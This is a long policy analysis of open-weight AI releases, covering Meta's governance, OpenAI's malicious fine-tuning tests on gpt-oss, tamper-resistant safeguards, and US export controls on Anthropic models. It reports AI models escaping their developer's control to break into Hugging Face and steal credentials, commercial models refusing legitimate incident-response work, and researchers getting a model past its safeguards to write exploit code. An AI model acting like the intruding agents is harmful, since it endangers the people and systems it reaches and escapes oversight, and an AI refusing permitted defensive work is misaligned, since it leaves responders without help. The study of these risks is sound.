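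It isn't clear whether that restriction affected Muse Spark Open. By October Meta was using a newly named Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the April rules may have changed. When Meta announced the release, it said the model met the required thresholds but didn't give its rating. If the rating was moderate before any safeguards, the extra safety training hardly mattered to the decision. If it was high, Meta needed evidence that the training would hold up against someone trying to remove it. A high rating is hard to dismiss because Wang described biological alerts during Muse Spark's development.

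### The gpt-oss tests

OpenAI had published a worked example of this kind of test a year earlier. In July 2025, days before the planned launch of gpt-oss, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for the second time that summer, saying the company needed to run more safety tests. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

Wallace and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, described the main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they rewarded the model for doing well on tasks related to creating threats, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges. This is a much tougher test than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests, because the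 researchers assumed that someone would remove the refusals.

They then made two comparisons. The first was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. The maliciously trained gpt-oss scored below o3, which gave OpenAI a simple argument:

gpt-oss after malicious training < o3 < the "High" threshold.

The second comparison was with open-weight models that anyone could already download. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss may have added slightly to what was possible in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. They say these results contributed to the decision to release it.

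The first comparison is more useful, because OpenAI's threshold doesn't move when a competitor publishes something. It still depends on o3's rating being right and on benchmarks that stand in for real attacks, since nobody tried to make a weapon. Attackers may also find better ways to train the same weights next year. A less capable open model might still be more dangerous than o3, because OpenAI could watch how people used o3 and ban them, which it can't do with gpt-oss. The second comparison's baseline keeps changing, which is the weakness Özcan and colleagues identified.

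So the tests delayed gpt-oss but didn't stop its release, and a company that runs such tests on a model behind the frontier should expect the same outcome. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than closed frontier models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. The article describes an unspoken agreement among American companies to release only models that are behind the frontier as open models, and objects that this leaves everyone else dependent on a few large firms. It argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when there is confident evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

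This argument has some merit. Comparing a model with existing ones can clear it for release if it is behind them, but reveals very little if it has no equals, so a cautious company will tend to keep its best models closed even if they are harmless. However, the article's claim that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" dates from August 2025, before Muse Spark set off Meta's alerts. Its more modest proposal holds up better. It would require outside evaluations before release if necessary, have the results shared with government institutes, and make the developer document why it went ahead. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method but made the decision itself.

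### Safeguards that survive release

Most safeguards can't withstand fine-tuning. If they could, the difference between open and closed release would narrow. Companies usually add safeguards at the end of training, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge and only learns not to share it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues write in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that existing methods of this kind have struggled to resist more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one small update to the weights).

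Before training, O'Brien and colleagues used automatic filters to remove documents about biological topics that could help an attacker. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well on everything else tested. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. When the researchers attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the models resisted more than ten times as long as those with the best safeguards added at the end of training.

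This is a big improvement, but it helps to work out how large an attack it was. Engineers estimate the computation needed for training as six operations per weight per token, so the longest attack took about

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A high-end AI chip running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do that in about nine hours. The attack therefore took little computing, and most of the attacker's difficulty would be in finding and preparing the text. O'Brien and colleagues didn't show what a group with a hundred times the budget could do. They also found a simpler way around the filter, which is to supply the missing information in the prompt or through search results. Filtering removes the model's own expertise but not its ability to read and reason, which may be all an attacker with the right documents needs.

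Filters also make mistakes, and avoiding them all is not feasible in a huge collection of text. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method that tolerates some mistakes. During training, they directed what the model learned about a chosen subject into weights reserved for it, then erased those weights afterwards. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as with a standard method that removes it after training. The experiments used small models, including one trained on Wikipedia with biology as the subject to remove, so they don't show whether the method would work on a model like Muse Spark Open.

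Better safeguards make an open release less dangerous, which also weakens the argument for preventing it. Under its April rules, for example, Meta might rate a model without dangerous biological knowledge as moderate risk even before considering safeguards, or it might count the model's safeguards as effective even against an attacker who can retrain it. Meta could then publish that version and keep the complete one for vetted researchers, an arrangement it already says could be valuable for chemistry and biology.

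They would probably help less with cybersecurity. Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, and Meta acknowledges that it is hard to separate offensive from defensive behaviour. A developer can remove a good deal of virology from a model without making it a worse programmer, but removing its understanding of software bugs would make it a worse coding assistant and so a worse product.

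### Who can overrule Zuckerberg

Meta has delayed a product for safety work when Zuckerberg agreed with it. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said Meta had held back its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe and secure. The account of the delay is his own, and he gave it while arguing that each lab should be responsible for its own pace. Muse is also a service that Meta runs itself, so this wasn't a decision about weights. It is much less clear what would happen if Zuckerberg wanted to publish a model that his staff or directors thought too dangerous.

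In most large companies, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders can replace the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls both steps because the company has two classes of voting shares. A Class A share, the kind that the public buys, has one vote. A Class B share has ten. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, shows that on 20 October 2026 the Chan Zuckerberg holding companies owned 315.8 million Class B shares, with about 56.1% of all votes. Those shares carry

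315.8 million × 10 = 3.16 billion votes,

out of a total of 3.16 ÷ 0.561 ≈ 5.63 billion. If Class A shares accounted for all the remaining votes, the holding companies would own only about 11% of Meta's shares. Some of those votes belong to other holders of Class B, so the real figure must be a little higher. Either way, control of the company takes a much smaller stake than half.

Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every Meta share one vote, but the company still has two classes of shares because Zuckerberg can outvote them. If every other shareholder supported a proposal, it would get 43.9% of the votes. The same limit applies to a proposal that Meta stop publishing weights, and shareholder proposals of that kind usually only advise the board anyway. Investors can still sell their shares or complain in public, and a high vote among independent shareholders would be embarrassing.

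The notice also shows how quickly Zuckerberg can act. The holding companies approved a change to Meta's charter, its basic governing document, by written consent, without waiting for a shareholder meeting. The change takes effect on 19 January 2027 and creates Class C shares, which have no votes. Meta will give shareholders one Class C share for every share they own, and can later use Class C shares to raise money and pay employees. Zuckerberg's control could last longer as a result, because issuing Class C shares doesn't dilute his majority the way issuing new Class A shares gradually does.

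### The promise about independent directors

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that relying on an "extreme concentration of power" to make AI safe is inherently problematic. An obvious objection is that he has the final say over Meta's models. In August 2026, he responded by promising a role for the company's independent directors, who are board members outside its management.

Accounts differ on how large that role would be. According to Business Standard, the board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* says the board would also decide whether each new model meets those criteria. It quotes Zuckerberg as writing that neither he nor anyone else should be solely responsible for deciding how superintelligence develops.

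The directors can veto a single release only if they judge each model as well as approve the rules. Suppose they approve a rule that no open-weight model may give significant help with biological weapons. If their job ends there, Wang's team runs the tests, decides whether the help is "significant" and publishes the model, and the directors may learn the details afterwards. If they also judge each model, they can look at the same evidence and refuse to release it.

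There is no public sign that the directors had either power when Muse Spark Open came out two months later. Meta's announcement didn't mention any approval by directors. The directors may have approved the criteria privately, but if Meta had just introduced independent approval, it would have had good reason to advertise it.

Zuckerberg made a related commitment on 29 September, after he and other technology executives met President Trump. B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026) reports him saying that the companies would combine internal risk assessments with outside audits, and that their boards would review the auditors' reports. Two weeks earlier, he had called independent evaluators "industry best practice", according to The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI*. An outside audit would make it harder for Meta to ignore a bad test result. But the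 release may not require the board's approval, and the auditors' report may arrive after the weights are public.

Even if independent directors had a formal veto over releases, Zuckerberg could use his voting majority to replace them. Writing the veto into Meta's charter would offer some protection, because the board normally has to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it. But he could first elect a more agreeable board and then approve the change by written consent. That would be slow and public, it might well lead to lawsuits and resignations, and he might decide that one model wasn't worth it. The directors could therefore delay a release and make it harder for him to insist, but they could not permanently stop him if he was determined to publish.

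## Public pressure and reports of misuse

People outside Meta don't decide what it releases, but they can embarrass the company or persuade a government to act against it. They have tried several times since 2023. There is no public evidence that any attempt made Meta withhold a model, and soon after two of them Meta gave more people access to its models.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican), who led the Senate subcommittee that covers privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of the first LLaMA. They complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks, even though a leak was predictable (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also wrote that when a user asked for a note in which the writer poses as somebody's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused but LLaMA wrote it.

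The senators asked Meta to answer nine questions within nine days, including how it had vetted the researchers, whether it had considered offering the model only through an API, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish. They did not ask Meta to stop publishing weights, and they accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field.

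Meta could ignore the letter without risking a fine, but the senators could hold hearings and draft laws. They also reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was already under a consent decree (a binding settlement) with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI in general. Zuckerberg reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI" but declined to comment further.

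Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 to the public. It had probably been preparing the release for months, so it may not have meant to defy the senators, but their letter didn't stop Meta. In February 2025, Meta published a policy on dangerous models, which it linked to the Seoul commitments rather than to the senators' letter.

### The protest in San Francisco

On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop publishing weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". The announcement, in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), quotes the organiser, Holly Elmore, who wanted governments to regulate AI like medicines or aircraft, so that developers would have to make a model safe before releasing it. As the protesters pointed out, Meta had also published a base version of Llama 2 with no safety training, so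 anyone who wanted a model without refusals could use that version.

DailyAI reported the usual reply, that open models spread access to the technology and earn trust through transparency. The protest threatened Meta with little except bad publicity. The announcement mentioned no boycott or lawsuit, and Meta's advertisers had no obvious reason to care about model weights. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* notes that Meta had "doubled down" by releasing Llama 2 before the protest.

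Meta kept releasing model weights for another year and a half. In December 2024, Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, told a conference that it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world where "we enclose AI and have an API for intelligence" (Hays, 2024). Nineteen months later, Meta was selling access to a closed model through an API. The available evidence doesn't show that the protesters caused this change. But when Alexandr Wang explained in 2026 why Muse Spark was closed, he said that risks are much harder to reduce once a model is open, which is close to what the protesters had been saying in 2023.

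### The Chinese military report

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of whom worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions about operations. A second paper, from a state aviation company, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

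The papers show that Chinese military researchers used Meta's weights, but reveal little about what they gained. The ChatBIT team claimed that its model beat some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't say how it measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. Joelle Pineau of Meta called the 100,000 records used for fine-tuning "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that they added much capability. She had an interest in saying so, but fine-tuning on so little data mostly changes a model's style and focus. Most of ChatBIT's capability presumably came from Llama itself.

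It isn't certain which model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA, which also came in a version with 13 billion weights. If the researchers used the earlier model, they may have got it from the leak, and keeping Llama 2 private would have made no difference.

Meta's licence terms already banned military use and espionage. Molly Montgomery, a Meta policy director, said that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". She was right, but the ban had no practical effect. RSIS (2025), a Singapore institute for security studies, also points out this weakness in such terms.

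The Reuters report contained no demand, but it could have harmed Meta more than the protest, because officials in Washington were already debating whether companies should publish such models at all. A law against publishing them would have ended Meta's approach of releasing its models openly. Within days, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence and security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 partner companies, including the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Another, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. Gizmodo described the move as a shift away from Meta's usage policy. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* adds that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand got similar access.

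Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the world would settle on an open-source standard for AI whether or not the United States took part, so the standard should be American. By this argument, Chinese interest in open models is a reason to publish more. His post doesn't mention ChatBIT, and several partners were already building on Llama, which suggests that the Reuters report affected the timing of the announcement more than the plan. The Pentagon's contractors now had a stake in Meta's releases, which made a ban less likely.

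### Hugging Face's defence

The next big dispute began in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a rigged dataset. Over a weekend, it collected passwords and other credentials and moved between internal systems. The security team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agent had done.

Hugging Face's team first tried leading commercial models, which refused to analyze the logs because they were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it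 didn't send any of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

Supporters of open weights used this to argue their case. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones will do. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes both men. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, which said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

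On 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its own closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Keeping the weights private didn't protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI had lost control of models it was running itself.

The incident is good evidence that an open-weight model can help a defender, but weaker evidence that companies must publish their best models for everyone. For example, Anthropic could let vetted security teams use a version with fewer refusals, though a team would have to arrange that before an attack and might have to send its logs to Anthropic. GLM-5.2 was also already public, so Hugging Face would have been able to defend itself even if Meta had never published another model.

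### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In the same month, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American systems. Reports also appeared that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to officials to oppose a ban. They feared that losing access to foreign models would weaken them and leave a few very large companies with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

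Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Meta, signed a second letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They made the economic argument that open weights let a hospital or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They added that customers could keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

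The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but thought prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that publishing the weights lets many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards. They added that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them concentrates the risk of failure. They asked the government to fund computing power and shared training data, avoid "premature restrictions", and treat distillation as a normal technique unless somebody does it unlawfully.

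Support for the letter spread quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was glad to see it, and Elon Musk endorsed it without signing (The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026)). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, which by then included OpenAI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 270 as of 3 August, including Google, Amazon and Musk's SpaceX but not Anthropic.

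Signing the open-weights letter committed nobody to publishing anything. Meta signed while its own best model was closed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta had just begun selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, so this is right only if that model doesn't count as one. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Hugging Face's business depends on hosting them. These circumstances explain why the companies agreed so easily, though they don't make the companies' arguments wrong.

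Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a statement published by the company. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and he wrote that it had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this threat exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army. To prevent such a government from gaining that lead, he wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation.

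Dario Amodei also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as their developers intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in these cases, because guardrails can be removed, use is hard to monitor and released weights can't be recalled. But a ban on American businesses using these models would not stop criminals. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* reports that in an essay the month before, he had said governments should be able to block models that fail such tests.

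The sharpest disagreement is over whether access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories assume it does. Amodei considers the opposite at least as likely, and biology is his main example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Hugging Face's experience supports the signatories on cybersecurity, because the company fixed the flaw in its software within days.

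Amodei's test could hurt Meta more than anything else critics asked for in these years, because it would come before release and might block open weights even where a closed version passed. As Amodei acknowledges, the test would have to be global to be effective, and China would have to take part. This is a serious weakness, because a purely American test could stop Meta while Moonshot went on publishing weights. Anthropic would benefit commercially if the test delayed its open competitors, though its own models would have to pass the same test.

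At a meeting in early August, White House officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt from the government's voluntary tests. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* called the decision a setback for Amodei. Six days after the meeting, Meta published Muse Glimmer and promised to open a larger model. When it did, Zuckerberg asked for fewer restrictions on the data that American labs may train on (Business Standard).

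### The record of misuse

The evidence that open-weight models have caused harm is strongest for sexual images. After the company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, people used it to make violent and sexual pictures, including fake pornography of real people. Blumenthal and Hawley cited this in a 2023 letter, but they seem to have garbled a statistic they included with it. The letter says that 96% of such images feature women, but the headline in its footnote says that 96% of some 15,000 deepfake videos were pornographic, which doesn't measure what people did with Stable Diffusion.

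The senators' example of sexual material about children came from ChatGPT, a closed model that had produced obscene text. They presented abuse of open models as a future danger, and it soon happened. By late 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, was reporting that offenders could download everything they needed to make such images and work offline, where no company could detect it. This harm is serious, and closed models would have made it more difficult. But making these images takes only a modest image generator, so preventing Meta from publishing a frontier language model would do very little to stop it.

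Cybercrime is harder to trace to open weights. The early examples from LLaMA were small, such as people using it to write Tinder profiles and chat with their matches. Criminals had also used ChatGPT for malware and phishing, so they did not need open weights. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described an attack it called Jadepuffer as the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, and later found a version aimed at companies' own trained AI models. Forlini, reporting on the attack, does not name the model used. It could have been an open model or a closed one whose safeguards the attackers had bypassed, so the attack can't be counted as evidence for either side.

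The concern about biology comes from test results rather than known attacks. In its safety report on the first Muse Spark, Meta said that the model's chemical and biological capabilities were likely to reach the "high risk" category before safeguards were added. Meta then released it as a closed model with several layers of protection. Muse Spark Open is based on a later version that was probably at least as capable before safeguards, so the open release probably depended on the extra safety training.

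A test can't show that anyone would succeed in making a weapon, since that also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A lack of known attacks is not very reassuring either. Society could respond to image abuse after seeing thousands of cases, but the first documented biological case might be a pandemic. Amodei therefore wants the evidence to come from tests.

### Whether one attack would end open releases

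A single grave attack, clearly traced to an open-weight model, might not end frontier releases. None of the cases above fits that description, so what follows is inference from how companies and governments behaved when less was at stake.

To trace an attack to a published model and blame the release for it, investigators would have to establish four things:

1. The attackers used AI for a step that mattered.
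2. The AI was this company's model, or a modified copy of it.
3. The attackers would have failed, or done much less damage, without it.
4. A closed version would have refused to help or exposed them.

Suppose investigators have a 70% chance of establishing each of the four points once they have established the ones before it. Their chance of establishing all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% is invented to illustrate how a case can fail even when every part of it is more likely than not.

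With open weights, the hardest point to establish may be which model was used. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the break-in and still could not tell which model was behind it. OpenAI, which had been running the models, identified them five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. When an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private machine, nobody has a record equivalent to OpenAI's. Police might seize the machine and find the files, or a hosting company might have kept logs. Otherwise, investigators would have to compare samples of text or code with the output of many models, some of which were trained on one another's answers.

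The third point gives the company an obvious defence. Meta could say that Kimi K3 would have helped the attackers just as much. As long as comparable models are available, that might well be true, and it would be almost impossible to disprove.

However, governments may not wait for proof. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models after reports that users could get around the safeguards on one of them, according to Forlini. After an attack that killed many people, strong suspicion that the attackers had used an open-weight model might be enough for an emergency order. Such an order could prevent the next American release, but it would not directly affect the model already used or a Chinese company's next one.

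A company left to decide for itself would have good reasons to restrict its next release rather than stop releasing weights altogether. It could publish a smaller model, keep the next one private for an extra year, remove dangerous biology from the training data, or give the weights to vetted researchers first. Any of these would let it tell the public it had acted and still keep the developers and hosting fees that open models bring. Meta already holds back its strongest model, so it might only need to lengthen the delay. After the ChatBIT report, Meta called the use unauthorised, played down the harm and found new customers. It could not respond that way after a mass killing, but it would still have the same commercial motives.

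The company's choice would probably depend on what had gone wrong. If the attackers had relied on specialised knowledge that the developer could have filtered out of the training data, releasing a model trained without it would be a credible response. If they had taken a model that passed every safety test and removed its refusals with a few days of fine-tuning, a smaller change would be much harder to defend, because they could do the same to the next model.

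## The export-control order against Anthropic and its reach over published weights

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to restrict its two most capable models, three days after their release. It used export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technical information may leave the country. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Neither model's weights had been published. The same power might work better against a company that is about to publish weights, because sending a file abroad is closer to an ordinary export than answering questions over the internet. But Commerce would have to act quickly, since these rules stop applying to most technology once somebody has published it.

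### From the letter to its withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners who use it to find and fix security flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, spoke to the administration on Thursday, and that the Commerce Department's letter followed at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

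The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

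Anthropic thought the danger was slight. It reports that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. This is an argument from marginal risk, made by the company under restriction. Commerce may have had another reason to act. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

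The Commerce Department eased the order on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to a list of "trusted partners" or to its own and its partners' foreign employees, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

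Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

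Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, did. Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Its main claim was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access, which left that question unanswered.

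### The authorities behind the letter

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine when an exporter needs a licence. Exporters usually find out from public rules and lists, but the bureau can act faster by sending a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a given export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, about particular customers in China. Nvidia received one in 2025. The Anthropic letter was much broader because it covered foreign nationals everywhere. It was also secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode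 ever appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two authorities cited in the letter. One is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a rule about exports that could help foreign military intelligence. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in one of a few countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau then reviews applications with a presumption of denial. This is an odd basis for cutting off Legion's staff in Canada, and Commerce didn't explain in the letter what military-intelligence use it feared.

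The other authority is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes the regulations. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision fits a new frontier model better and doesn't require a link to any country's military intelligence. But Commerce still has to show that the company is exporting something.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

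The regulations treat two kinds of transaction as exports. The first is sending an item out of the country. The second, called a "deemed export," is releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as sending it to that person's home country.

The *Harvard Law Review* argues that chatting with Fable is neither. A user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. When the bureau revised its definitions in 2016, it said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. It also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

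Commerce's best response is probably that a foreign laboratory could use distillation. If it can train a good imitation on enough of Fable's answers, access to those answers gives it much of what the weights would. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to older software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a machine-readable version called object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make an answer a release. This is a good argument about the existing rules, but distillation may transfer a model's abilities so effectively that Commerce would want to change the rules.

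The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop some other controlled item. But Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such item.

### If Meta received the same letter

Most of these doubts don't apply when the export is a file. If someone in Toronto downloads Muse Spark Open from an American server, the weights themselves leave the country, and Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreign national access to weights is probably a release of technology.

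The military-intelligence rule would fit better too. A closed developer can try to exclude Chinese intelligence officers, but they can download published weights like anyone else. Commerce could also point to ChatBIT, the intelligence-gathering tool that Chinese military researchers built on Llama. That might not be enough, because the rule covers military intelligence organisations, and some of ChatBIT's developers worked at research institutes. The rule names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, and its list for China isn't exhaustive. But it also defines a military-intelligence "end use" in terms of certain controlled military items, and Commerce would have to explain how a general-purpose model met that definition.

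For an open-weight release, a licence requirement this broad would amount to a ban. Anthropic already knew who its customers were and still couldn't sort them by nationality. The operator of a public download site knows much less about its users, and those users can pass the files on. An earlier article in Just Security makes a similar objection to export controls on open models in general. It says that developers would have to vet their users, which would destroy "the core of open access", and that such controls would do little about misuse by Americans.

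Meta would have a defence that Anthropic mostly lacked. The current published exclusion, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, places unclassified technology or software outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and lists posting on a public website as one way to do this. Section 744.22 covers only items subject to the regulations, so if the exclusion applies, the government cannot use that section to send a letter.

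Anthropic's claim to the exclusion seems weak, because the company sold the public access to Fable's answers but kept the weights to itself, although *Harvard Law Review* treats the claim as plausible. A company that has posted its weights for anyone to download has a far better claim.

### A letter the day before publication

Suppose Meta plans to publish a model on Thursday and the letter arrives on Wednesday. The weights are still private, so the exclusion for published material doesn't yet apply. Meta could apply for a licence and expect a refusal, or publish anyway and argue that publication removes the weights from control.

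The rule's history helps Meta. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the current definition in 2015, one commenter observed that it seemed to let people free technology from controls simply by publishing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", and a third warned of intentional abuse. The bureau still kept the definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the regulations. The current text lists exceptions to this exclusion, but none for items covered by an "is informed" letter.

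Commerce would answer that the weights are still controlled when they leave Meta, so the first transfer to a foreign national breaks the order even if later copies are not controlled. It could add that in 2016 the bureau was describing a general rule, not inviting a company to defeat a specific order by disobeying it. The text seems to favor Meta, but a judge might well be reluctant to accept that the only way to escape a national-security order is to do what it forbids.

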